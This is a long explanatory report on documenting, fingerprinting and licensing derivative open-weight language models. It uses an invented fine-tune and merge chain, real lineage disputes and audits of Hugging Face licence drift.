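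The harmless set tests for over-refusal, or declining requests that carry no real risk, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Alder-Clinic declined fewer of these requests, but this is weak evidence that it over-refuses less. If six questions went from declined to answered and one went the other way, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

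The results on harmful requests are more worrying. The refusals may have weakened even though the two intervals just overlap. If 13 requests went from declined to answered and only one went the other way, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 500 tries. The nurses never meant to weaken these refusals, and they should try to restore them before release, or at least publish the result.

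Most of this fits in a short record:

| Entry | Alder-Clinic 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Parent | Alder, with the commit and the hash of each weights file |
| Relation and licence | Fine-tune; Alder community licence |
| Training data | 12,000 Spanish questions and answers from the university, version 2, without those about children |
| Teacher models | A commercial chatbot drafted about half of the answers; name and version unknown |
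| Value change | Gives exact adult doses; follows national guidelines as of January 2026 |
| Reason and users | Members need doses during a shift; for nurses and doctors, not patients |
| Who decided | The association's clinical committee, with a contact address |
| Test, before and after | Dose questions answered: 38 and 160 of 200 in English, 22 and 91 of 100 in Spanish. Harmless questions declined: 9 and 4 of 100 |
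| Known faults | 7 of 91 Spanish answers conflict with the guidelines; answers 17 of 100 harmful requests, against 5 for Alder |
| Not tested | Children's doses, long conversations, merged or quantized copies |

The last line is for people like the hobbyist. Chae and colleagues include in their template a similar notice that the safety information applies only to one release and that anyone who changes the model must update or replace that information. They allow makers to refer to the parent's card but not to copy it word for word. Alder-Mix's own record could be four lines long, provided one of them was "not tested on medical questions". That line would have given the firm behind the pharmacy's chat window a clear reason to run its own test.

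If the nurses later fix the wrong doses, they can enter the corrected model under `new_version` on the old card, and the hub will show a link to it. This won't alert people who have already downloaded the old one.

### How far practice falls short

In the snapshot that Laufer and colleagues studied, 67% of the models had a card, and the median card was about 238 words long. They report that models with known relatives almost always have cards, but this is weak evidence that derivatives are well documented. Uploaders declare a model's parent in the card file, so a derivative without a card usually has no declared parent and won't be counted among the models with known relatives.

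A parent's card was also, on average, about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues found this wording only among fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that training software writes it. A program can record settings more reliably than a person can, but it can't supply the maker's reasons for wanting fewer refusals. Shorter cards therefore tend to leave out information at the point where values may have changed.

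The labelled fields have gaps too. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left more than half of the licence and relation fields empty. Their tool, SemFin, predicts the missing fields from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file, which software needs to load the model. These names often change when someone adapts a model. For example, many derivatives lose general settings such as "temperature" and gain settings for quantization or a particular task. SemFin bases its predictions on patterns in models whose fields are complete. In tests, it correctly identified the type of model in 97.7% of cases and its task in 91.3%.

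Ajibode and colleagues then used SemFin to fill in missing relations and licences for 167,089 models. The number of chains in which every step had a known method roughly quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. Their abstract describes this as growth of 75.9%, but that figure is the increase as a share of the final total.

This shows how much of the hub's history its uploaders have left unlabelled, but it can't replace their own declarations. SemFin infers how a model was derived from its parent but doesn't identify the parent. Errors also compound along a chain. If each label had a 90% chance of being right, a chain of three would have only about a 73% chance of being entirely right. A predicted licence gives nobody permission to use a model. A fine-tuned model can also stop refusing requests while every setting in its configuration file keeps its name, so the file offers little help in finding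 changed values.

The most popular models are better documented. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 99.6% had a model card, 85.0% stated a licence, 75.2% had what they call safety-specific fields, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists uses that the developer forbids.

The 75.2% figure is probably too high, because Chae and colleagues identified safety content by searching the cards for keywords. Their list includes "availability", "ecosystem" and any word that starts with "capabilit", so a card that merely advertises a model's capabilities could count. They also criticize many safety sections for offering only general warnings, without describing a test or an observed failure. They found that a model's downloads had almost no relationship with how much safety and governance vocabulary its card contained,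 whereas the developer's identity mattered a good deal. Users evidently don't push developers to improve their documentation just by choosing which models to download.

### Bills of materials and signatures

Model cards are hard to compare by computer because every maker arranges the text differently. A bill of materials solves this with a fixed format. The idea comes from manufacturing, where it lists a product's parts. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so a company can find which of its products contain a faulty one. Two widely used formats are SPDX, developed under the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that the existing standards fall short for AI because datasets and repeated fine-tuning create histories that ordinary software doesn't have.

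*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with a list of details that matter for security. Both formats have a place for the model's name, version and licence. CycloneDX also has a place for the hashes of individual files, but the paper finds no clear equivalent in SPDX. It finds no place in either format for the quantization scheme, a declared marker of the model's family or evidence of who published the model. For now, several of the details that distinguish a derivative from its parent have to go in the model card.

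A fixed format also can't supply information that nobody wrote down. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to generate CycloneDX bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool gave the bills an average completeness score of 54.31 out of 100. Every bill had all the required fields, but the part that draws on the model card was only 19.51% complete on average. About 73% of the bills listed a licence and 39% listed a dataset. Only 211 of the 97,940 bills had a real description instead of a placeholder.

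The overall score reflects the tool as much as the uploaders. Every bill had complete required fields because the tool fills them in automatically. In the metadata category, nearly every bill had the same two of five fields, so almost all scored 40%, and a more diligent uploader would probably have scored no better. The figures for datasets and descriptions are better evidence of what makers leave out.

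A digital signature lets anyone check that a model's files have not changed since whoever holds a secret key signed them. The publisher uses the key to sign the files' hashes. Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue this way, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), but the people who download them have to set up the check themselves.

A signature doesn't show that a model is safe, or that it came from the parent on its card. The uploader of Alder-Blunt could sign every release and remain anonymous, although the signatures would show that the same key signed them all. People who run quantized copies can't check them against the original developer's signature, because the developer signed different files. The re-packager can sign the copy, but, as Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest one could just as easily sign a tampered copy. To confirm that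 the copy matches the original, someone has to quantize the signed original again and get exactly the same file.

Liu and Tsai checked whether this would be possible for 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in the GGUF format. None recorded the compiler and processor settings, partly because the format has no field for them, and only 19 model cards gave the release of the quantizing program. For up to 148, the original weights and any calibration data were available, so the missing build details were the only obstacle. These details take a line or two to write. A patient checker can also guess them. Liu and Tsai rebuilt the four-bit file for three of the four Qwen models from published information by trying likely settings.

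The three kinds of record work best together. The firm behind the pharmacy's chat window could search its bills of materials for every product that uses Alder-Mix, and check a signature to confirm that it has the hobbyist's file. It would still need the model card to learn that nobody had tested the model on medicines.

### Cost, safetywashing and self-reporting

Chae and colleagues acknowledge research on nutrition labels and privacy notices which found that compulsory disclosure often costs a lot and informs few people. They reply that model cards have more technically capable readers, and that good voluntary records may persuade lawmakers not to impose stricter ones. This is a fair answer about readers, but it doesn't work for everyone who would have to write the records. The safety card has eight main sections and dozens of boxes, while most of the accounts that 10a Labs found altering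 models had published only one altered model. A hobbyist will probably skip a form that long.

It makes more sense for the work to depend on what a person changed. A re-packager needs to record the parent's hash, the program's release and settings, and the calibration file, all of which a script can write. Someone who merges models should add the recipe and a brief test in the parents' specialist subjects. Only a maker who sets out to change a model's values needs the full record. The nurses' test has 500 questions and produces 1,000 replies, which take each marker a little over eight hours at half a minute per reply. That is reasonable to ask of an association that offers a model to clinicians, but a lot to ask of someone sharing an experiment.

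Safetywashing means publishing safety information that makes a model look safer without making it safer. Chae and colleagues try to prevent it by asking for observed behaviour instead of general principles. Their template still allows some safetywashing, because a maker can tick a box such as "Resists translation-based bypasses" in a second, and numerical safety benchmarks are optional. Counts from a before-and-after test are harder to fake if the maker also publishes the questions and the marks, because anyone can download both models and repeat the test. This remains true if the maker withholds the replies to harmful requests.

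Self-reporting is the most serious weakness. A maker who wants downloads has a reason to leave out bad results. Chae and colleagues reply that selective disclosure becomes harder when the model card, the use policy and the licence have to be consistent. But the same person may write or choose all three, and a consistent account can still be false. Their other suggestion, checks by outsiders, is more convincing.

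Hugging Face has begun to support such checks. Its *Evaluation Results* describes a feature, still in progress, that lets anyone propose a test score for any model. These scores carry a community label, and a separate "verified" badge marks tests that ran on Hugging Face's own service. The feature accepts only benchmarks the company has approved, so the nurses' Spanish questions would not qualify unless the association registered them.

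Outsiders can also compare a model's weights with those of the parent named on its card. They have much less evidence of who asked for a change and why. If Alder-Clinic's card credits a change to a clinical committee, the best evidence is the committee's own confirmation, so the record needs a contact address.

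## Checking a claimed parent against the weights

Hugging Face doesn't check the parent that an uploader declares against the model's files. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that a wrong entry need not be dishonest, since the uploader may have made a mistake or a third party may have re-uploaded someone else's file. Whatever the cause, if Alder-Clinic really descended from a model other than Alder, its users would be consulting the wrong licence and safety tests.

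Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, tried to map the family relations of the roughly 1.5 million models then on the hub. Over 60% of the map was missing, which they attribute mainly to uploaders who don't name a parent. MobileNet, a family of image models with over 70 million downloads a month, had only five documented fine-tunes. Some blank parent fields are correct, since a model trained from scratch has no parent. Even when an uploader names a parent, that model may have been deleted. Of 33,870 models at the top of a family, 1,612 were no longer on the hub, and one deleted image model had left 3,038 broken references.

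One way to check a claimed parent is to compare its weights with those of the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, whereas two models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with unrelated weights. A fingerprint is a set of measurements that identifies a model in this way. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts fingerprints with watermarks, which a developer has to plant in a model before releasing it. A fingerprint uses features the model already has, so it works even if the developer did nothing to prepare for it.

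### Disputes over a model's origin

In July 2025, an anonymous account called HonestAGI suggested that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. HonestAGI had measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, which relate the words of a text to one another, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' layer-by-layer measurements. Zhang (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, reports that the account also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code. Huawei replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The analysis had disappeared from GitHub by the time the news site The Decoder covered the dispute, although an archived copy remained.

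A correlation of 0.927 means little without the scores of unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir report that these are roughly 0.3 to 0.7, which makes 0.927 look unusual. But that range comes from a paper by HonestAGI, the accuser, which also supplied the 0.927, and no neutral party was able to repeat the calculations. The copyright notice suggests that Huawei reused some code, which is common and doesn't require reusing any weights.

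Bin Adil and Aamir describe two disputes from 2024 that had clearer outcomes. The makers of Reflection-70B marketed it as a breakthrough fine-tune until volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and found the claims did not hold up. Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

Accusers can also be wrong. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seokhyun, who runs a Korean AI company, claimed that the startup Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage had entered Solar in a government programme that required teams to train their models from scratch, and the first evaluation was due four days later. Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside each layer. The next day, Upstage disclosed its entire training record in a live stream.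 Ko apologised the day after and said he had gone public before finishing his checks, as The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports.

According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, Upstage's technical defence was that the LayerNorm weights in question make up about 0.0004% of the model and that their cosine similarity is high between almost any two models. For example, suppose one model has the LayerNorm weights 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and another has 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Their cosine similarity is 0.99 because all the numbers are close to 1. Their correlation, which subtracts each model's average first, is −0.5. In a later analysis, *solar vs glm*, Ko's company accepted that LayerNorm weights alone can't settle whether one model derives from another.

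According to Digital Today, Upstage had also used parts of an open-source codebase for Solar, and it corrected the licence notice to cite that code's licence accurately. As with Pangu, this was evidence about the code rather than the weights.

Upstage could answer within a day because it had full training records and staff to present them. A hobbyist facing the same accusation would probably have neither, and might never be able to disprove it.

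### How modelDNA compares weights

Bin Adil and Aamir, independent researchers, released modelDNA in July 2026 so that anyone could run and repeat such a comparison. They designed the tool on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed match.

The tool starts by reading a small part of the suspect model over the internet. It takes 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights from each large weight matrix, or about 524,000 weights per matrix. The blocks' positions depend on the matrix's role, layer and size, not on its contents, so the tool samples any two models of the same shape at the same places. For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about two minutes and downloads 100 to 300 MB instead of the full model.

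It then compares the sample with stored fingerprints of 37 base models, using four signals.

| Signal | What the tool compares | Still useful after |
|---|---|---|
| Spread curves | How widely the weights vary in each layer's main matrices | Fine-tuning and further pretraining |
| Small vectors | LayerNorm weights and similar short lists, which it reads in full | Heavy further training |
| Direct samples | The sampled weights themselves, position by position | Ordinary fine-tuning |
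| Spectra | The 32 largest singular values of matrices in some layers, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs | Reordering or rotating the weights |

The first signal is the one HonestAGI used on Pangu, and the second includes the kind of weights that misled Ko. Combining all four signals makes it less likely that one misleading similarity decides the result. The stored models also include OpenLLaMA, which has the same shape as Meta's Llama but was trained independently. A tool that compared shapes instead of weights would wrongly match the two.

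A standard formula turns the average score on each signal, x₁ to x₄, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄))

Bin Adil and Aamir fitted b and the four w's on artificial models. They didn't let any w be negative, so greater similarity can never lower the probability. If the tool can't compute a signal, it fills in the average for unrelated pairs, which pulls the result towards "no match". Its report also prints the scores of unrelated pairs beside the suspect's, to avoid the kind of argument that followed HonestAGI's claim, which was over a score given without any comparison.

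The tool returns one of eight verdicts: exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, same lineage (a descendant with heavier changes), likely merge, same family but unresolved, no match, or insufficient evidence. A positive match requires a probability of at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, the tool reports "same family, unresolved". If two candidates from the same family score within 0.03 of each other, it reports a tie. It reports a conflict with the model card only if the card lists a parent and the weights strongly contradict it, so an empty field never counts against an uploader.

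### How much a clean test proves

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 published models whose parents they could confirm from the developers' own documents. They compared the models with eight possible parents and excluded two difficult cases from the score. The tool ranked the true parent first for each of the other 13. None of 107 comparisons between unrelated models reached the 0.90 threshold.

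To see what zero false matches in 107 comparisons is worth, suppose that the true rate of false matches is q and that the comparisons are independent. The chance of seeing none in n comparisons is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. With 107 comparisons, the upper limit on the false-match rate is about 2.8%. Because modelDNA compares each model with 37 bases, the average scan would produce about one false match at that rate. Nothing in the results suggests that the tool is this unreliable, but a test of this size can't rule it out.

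Even 2.8% is optimistic, because the comparisons are not independent. All 107 pairs come from just 21 models (13 derivatives and eight possible parents). Two of the derivatives, Zephyr and AlphaMonarch, descend from Mistral models, so comparing each of them with Llama is close to running the same test twice. If the 107 pairs contained only as much information as 21 independent ones, the limit would be about 13%. The perfect score on true parents is even weaker evidence, because 13 successes out of 13 are compatible with a miss rate of up to 21%.

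Bin Adil and Aamir interpret the result as "no errors at this scale". They also write that no score fell in the uncertain band between 0.50 and 0.90, but their table gives 0.66 as the highest score for an unrelated pair. The abstention rule therefore helped avoid false matches.

The score excludes two cases. One is SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers built it from a 32-layer model that they expanded to 48 layers. The tool returned "no match" because the layer counts differed, so that verdict is poor evidence that a maker trained a model independently. The other is a quantized copy in a format the tool can't fully read. The tool gave no verdict, but it still ranked the true parent first.

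The tool can also mistake a lightly fine-tuned model for a copy. One of the 13 scored models, Nous-Hermes, had weights so close to its parent's (a cosine similarity of 0.9998) that the tool classified it as a quantized copy instead of a fine-tune. A model whose refusals were removed with a small edit might be classified the same way, so a model labeled a copy may not behave like its parent.

*Stemma* (2026) identifies models from their responses to 40 probes drawn from exam questions. It uses a larger test, with 672 unrelated pairs, and measures performance at low rates of false matches because false claims can have serious legal and reputational consequences. Even with no false matches among 672 independent pairs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 4,500 in a million.

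Switching to another kind of fingerprint doesn't remove the problem. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that fingerprints based on weights can fail after a model has changed, while those based on its internal signals may make unrelated models look highly similar. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* offers formal statistical guarantees, but their value depends on how well their assumptions fit the models being compared.

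Checking a declared parent is much less likely to produce a false match than searching for an undeclared one, because the checker makes only one comparison and already has a reason to expect a match. A searcher makes dozens of comparisons for every model, and one may match by chance, so a match is a good reason to ask the maker for an explanation before accusing anyone in public.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

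A merge has several parents, so finding the closest one is not enough. Merge decomposition starts from the finished model and works out each parent's share, which in some methods, such as the one in *Darwin Family* (2026), varies from one weight matrix to the next:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

Here y is the sample of weights from the merge, and the x's are samples from the candidate parents. Since modelDNA samples all the models at the same positions, a relation between the full weights also holds for the samples. The tool chooses the shares that minimize the total squared error.

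Take four weights from the models in the invented chain.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.500 | −0.300 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Alder-Clinic | 0.510 | −0.300 | 0.780 | 0.210 |
| Alder-Blunt | 0.500 | −0.280 | 0.805 | 0.210 |
| Alder-Mix | 0.506 | −0.292 | 0.790 | 0.210 |

Alder-Clinic and Alder-Blunt have a cosine similarity of 0.999, because both consist mostly of Alder. If the tool fitted their raw weights without fixing the sum of the shares, a tiny error could change the answer completely. It therefore subtracts the shared base first. In thousandths, the differences from Alder are:

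- Alder-Clinic: c = (10, 0, −20, 10)
- Alder-Blunt: b = (0, 20, 5, 10)
- Alder-Mix: m = (6, 8, −10, 10)

Multiplying c and b position by position and adding the results gives zero, so the two differences are at right angles. In real models, differences from separate training runs are nearly so. This makes it possible to calculate each share separately:

Alder-Clinic: m·c / c·c = (60 + 0 + 200 + 100) / 600 = 0.6

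Alder-Blunt: m·b / b·b = (0 + 160 − 50 + 100) / 525 = 0.4

These are the hobbyist's original numbers, and they leave no share for Alder. Suppose rounding in Alder-Mix-4bit changes m to (7, 8, −10, 9). The shares become 0.60 and 0.38, leaving 0.02 for Alder. So a small share for the base may come from rounding rather than a third ingredient.

The method also works on real merges. The maker of Monarch-7B published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents, and modelDNA recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The maker of NeuralPipe-7B varied the shares from layer to layer, and the recovered shares had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve for the attention matrices.

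A close fit alone doesn't prove that a model is a merge, because all the fine-tunes of one base resemble each other. The tool therefore measures what fraction of the best single parent's error is removed by using a mixture of parents instead. A fine-tune that is only a sibling of the candidates scores about 0.25 by chance, so the tool requires at least 0.30. Monarch-7B scored 0.219, so the verdict was "ambiguous" even though the estimated parent shares were nearly right. Its maker had used a method that randomly drops some of the parents' changes, which adds noise, and two of the parents were almost indistinguishable.

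The result also depends on the list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B. When its true parent was on the list, the tool gave that parent a share of 1.000. When the list included only more distant ancestors, one of them received 0.44 because of shared ancestry, which an investigator could mistake for evidence of how the model was made. The same mistake could happen with Alder-Mix if the uploader of Alder-Blunt deleted it and nobody had kept a copy or a fingerprint. Even a correct share describes only the weights, not necessarily how responsibility should be divided.

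### Inferring parent and child from likelihoods

A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which of two models came first. Upload dates usually do. In the documented relations that Horwitz and colleagues examined, the model higher up the family tree had the earlier date in 99.73% of cases. But dates don't help if the verifier can reach the models only through an online service that hides the files' history.

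Ogawa and colleagues infer which of two models is the parent from the probabilities each assigns to known training examples. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of a given answer, and fine-tuning on that answer raises those probabilities. A child model keeps most of the increases from its parent's earlier training and gains another from its own. For each training task, the method subtracts one model's average log-probability per piece of text from the other's.

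Suppose Alder gives the university's answers an average log-probability of −2.0 and Alder-Clinic gives them −1.4. The difference from Alder to Alder-Clinic is +0.6. On two tasks that neither maker used for training, it is +0.02 and −0.03. Ogawa and colleagues score a possible parent as follows:

s = largest difference − max(second-largest difference, |smallest difference|)

With Alder as the parent, s = 0.6 − 0.03 = 0.57. With Alder-Clinic as the parent, every difference changes sign, and s = 0.03 − 0.6 = −0.57. A grandparent would also score lower than a parent, because two rounds of training would produce two large differences. The method then picks the family tree with the highest total score.

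Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 small family trees they had built. With 100 training examples per task, the method found the right parent for 74.0% of the models. With similar examples not used for training, the figure fell to 55.8%, against 50.7% for a simpler comparison of the models' outputs. Outsiders will usually have to rely on similar examples, since few makers publish their exact training data. The tests were also easier because the verifier knew the base model and all the training tasks, no model was missing from the tree, and there were no merges.

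For an open-weight model, comparing the weights is the better choice. When Ogawa and colleagues did this on the same trees, they recovered every parent-child link, but not which model was the parent. The likelihood method is more useful to a customer such as a hospital that buys access to a fine-tuned model through a supplier's service and wants to know whether the model came from the agreed parent.

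### What a match leaves open

Distillation copies no weights, so modelDNA can't detect it. It would miss the commercial chatbot that may have drafted some of the university's answers. A maker who wants to conceal a model's origin can also alter the weights to defeat known fingerprints.

A match shows that one model descends from another, but it doesn't identify who changed the model's values. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that it becomes harder to determine who is responsible for harm when many people modify and redistribute a model. An investigator might establish that Alder-Mix is 0.4 Alder-Blunt and still not know who trained Alder-Blunt, which examples they used or whether they meant to remove its warnings. The account that published a file may not belong to the person who trained it. Answering those questions requires training records, account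 records or testimony from the people involved.

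## Working out which licence terms still bind

A licence states what the owner of a work allows others to do with it, and on what conditions. Someone who publishes a derivative needs permission from everyone with rights in the file, not only from the maker of its direct parent. Suppose the uploader of Alder-Blunt labelled it "Apache 2.0", a licence that allows almost any use. The hobbyist who merged it would still be bound by the conditions that the company attached to Alder, because the uploader had no power to waive them.

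The hobbyist can work out what applies to Alder-Mix in five steps:

1. List every ancestor, with the datasets and teacher models behind each one. The model tree is the place to start, and a comparison of weights can catch a wrong parent.
2. Read the text of each licence, in the version that came with those weights, and save a copy.
3. Collect the duties that pass to people who publish or use a derivative.
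4. Look for duties that nobody can meet at the same time.
5. Choose a licence for the new model that respects every duty. If there is none, ask an owner for permission or replace the ancestor that causes the conflict.

The version matters because developers change their terms between releases. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) compares the licences of two models that Meta released three months apart. In the later licence, Meta dropped a ban on using Llama to improve other large language models, tightened the wording on branding and attached a new use policy.

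Google and Meta have since gone further by releasing models under Apache 2.0. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), that licence covers the Gemma 4 models, while Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* still govern earlier ones. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for an August 2026 model, lists the same licence. Neither switch changes the terms of older models, so someone who fine-tunes Llama 4 today still takes on Meta's conditions.

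### What each licence requires

Even permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 have conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) summarises these as requirements to include the full licence text, give a copyright notice and keep the credits of earlier makers. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) adds rules on naming and use. Some makers use Creative Commons licences, which are meant for content such as text and images, and others use OpenRAIL-M, an AI model licence that lists forbidden uses.

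| Licence | What the publisher of a derivative must do | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Include the licence text and copyright notice | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Include the licence text, keep copyright and attribution notices, mark changed files | None |
| Llama 4 | Include the licence and a "Notice" file with Meta's wording; display "Built with Llama"; begin the model's name with "Llama" | Meta's use policy. Companies that already had over 700 million monthly users at release need separate permission |
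| Gemma terms (before Gemma 4) | Include the terms and a "Notice" file; mark changed files; write Google's use restrictions into any agreement with recipients, and tell them so | Google's prohibited use policy |
| OpenRAIL-M | Pass on the use restrictions | The licence's own list; licences of this type forbid uses such as surveillance |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | Credit the maker | No commercial use |
| CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Credit the maker; share changed versions on the same or compatible terms | No commercial use |

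A publisher who sees "MIT" in a licence's name and assumes that the ordinary terms apply could miss conditions the developer added. For example, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, uses a modified MIT licence, a type that Chae and colleagues class as partly restrictive.

Meta's and Google's terms also extend to models that contain none of the original weights. Meta's naming rule covers any published model trained on Llama's output. Google counts a model as a Gemma derivative if its maker trained it on Gemma's output to make it perform similarly to Gemma. If the chatbot that drafted half of the university's answers ran on Llama 4, the wording of Meta's licence would require the nurses to call their model something like Llama-Alder-Clinic, even though Llama appears nowhere in its model tree and they may never have agreed to Meta's terms. They can't check whether it did, because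 their record lists the teacher model as unknown.

Distillation can also leave a model under two sets of terms. Chae and colleagues cite DeepSeek's distilled models, which are under both the MIT licence and the licences of the base models DeepSeek started from. Someone who checks only the MIT licence will miss the base model's terms.

Fine-tuners have rights of their own. Under the Llama 4 licence, the maker of a derivative owns it as far as Meta is concerned, but Meta still owns the original material inside it. Google lets makers add terms for their changes as long as those terms don't conflict with its own. If Alder's licence worked the same way, the nurses could add conditions to Alder-Clinic but couldn't remove any of Alder's.

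It is less clear whether the parent model's licence covers an adapter, because the adapter file copies nothing from the parent. Google's definition of derivatives includes "works based on Gemma", which is probably broad enough to cover an adapter. If someone merges the adapter into its parent, as the uploader of Alder-Blunt did, the resulting file contains the parent's weights, so the parent's licence clearly applies.

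### A merge with 19 ancestors

*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that traces licences through declared family relations. One example is NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1, a merge from the account Kukedlc. Its metadata lists three parents, but the tool found 19 ancestors with differing licence conditions.

| Ancestor | Licence | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | Llama 3 licence | Meta's notice, branding rules and use policy |
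| Llama-3-Unholy-8B | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No commercial use |
| Llama-3-Soliloquy-8B-v2 | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | No commercial use, and the same or compatible terms for changed versions |

The root model is Llama 3, so the publisher has to follow the Llama 3 licence, not the one for Llama 4. For example, the required notice begins "Meta Llama 3 is licensed under". The publisher should also check the merge's name against the Llama 3 branding rules, because the name begins with "Neural".

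The ban on commercial use carries over to the merge, so it can't go into a paid product without permission, regardless of its own label. The two Creative Commons licences are compatible, since releasing the merge under CC BY-NC-SA would satisfy both.

The share-alike condition is hard to combine with Meta's terms. CC BY-NC-SA requires the publisher to release a changed version on the same or compatible terms, and doesn't allow extra restrictions. Meta requires the publisher to pass on Meta's agreement, which comes with a long list of forbidden uses. On a strict reading, no licence for the merge can satisfy both.

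On a more lenient reading, Soliloquy's maker could license only their own changes, because the rest of the model was Meta's. Meta's restrictions would then have applied before the merge, so the publisher would not be adding them. The publisher could comply by attaching both licences and explaining what each covers. It isn't clear which reading a court would accept, so a cautious publisher would ask Soliloquy's maker for permission or repeat the merge without that model. Leaving it out would solve the share-alike problem, but Unholy would still make the merge non-commercial.

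The tool also raised an alert meant for models that are labelled with a Llama licence but have no official Llama ancestry, even though it had traced this model to Meta's own Llama 3. Han and colleagues describe their alerts as indications of risk, not legal findings, so someone still has to read the licences.

Most conflicts are easier to resolve. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the licences of models with those of the applications that use them. They found that choosing a different licence for the application would fix 86.4% of the conflicts. Fixing most of the rest would require a different model.

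### Missing labels and broken terms

Han and colleagues ran their tool on 908,449 models with at least one declared relative on Hugging Face, and it flagged 55.46% of them. The most common flag, on 50.6% of the models, was for a licence label that was missing, unknown or inconsistent with other details such as the model's name, so the total doesn't show that more than half break a licence. The tool found that 119,898 models (13.2%) had lost restrictive terms from an ancestor.

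These groups overlap a good deal. About 504,000 models have some flag and 459,745 have a label problem, so only about 44,000 have other flags alone. At least 75,000 of the models that lost restrictive terms must also have a label problem. The totals don't show how many of these have a false label and how many have no label.

The results for each kind of derivative are more useful.

| Derivative | Parents with no licence | Derivatives with no licence | Links where a permissive licence replaced a restrictive one |
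|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |
| Adapter | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |
| Quantized copy | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |
| Merge | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |

The last column measures licence drift, in which a derivative carries a more permissive licence than its parent's terms allow. People who see a blank licence field can tell that they need to look further, but a Llama derivative labelled "Apache 2.0" misleads them, and its maker has probably broken Meta's terms as well. The 8.05% for fine-tunes is therefore a better measure of breaches than the headline figure of 55.46%. It is still only an estimate, because some makers may include the right licence file under a wrong label, and some may leave out both the file and the label.

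Han and colleagues suggest that people who have spent money and effort on fine-tuning wrongly assume the result is entirely theirs. The ownership clause in Meta's licence makes this an understandable mistake. The gap for adapters may simply arise because the training software that fills in the model card leaves the licence field blank.

Han and colleagues also report that 86.53% of the links between merges and their parents are in conflict. But they count a link as conflicting if either model has any flag, so a link to a parent with no licence label would be included even if the person who made the merge did everything correctly.

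A research group at Queen's University in Canada has published three audits that extend beyond the hub to the applications people build. For the 2025 audit, on licence drift, Jewitt and colleagues collected data on 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. They also searched GitHub for code that loads any of 9,112 popular models, and found 136,375 repositories. They could classify both licences for 362,424 links between a model and an application, and the licences conflicted in 35.5% of those links. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence such as Llama's and the application had a permissive one.

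The result depends heavily on the rules used to compare the licences. The conflict rate was 1.1% with a compatibility table from an earlier study and 3.2% with one from the European Union. Jewitt and colleagues argue that their own table is better because the older ones weren't designed for AI-specific terms. That is a good reason to prefer it, but a conflict in the table isn't necessarily a breach. A developer can put an MIT licence on their own code and follow the model's terms separately. Many applications contain only the model's name and download the weights from the hub when they run, so their developers may never distribute the model.

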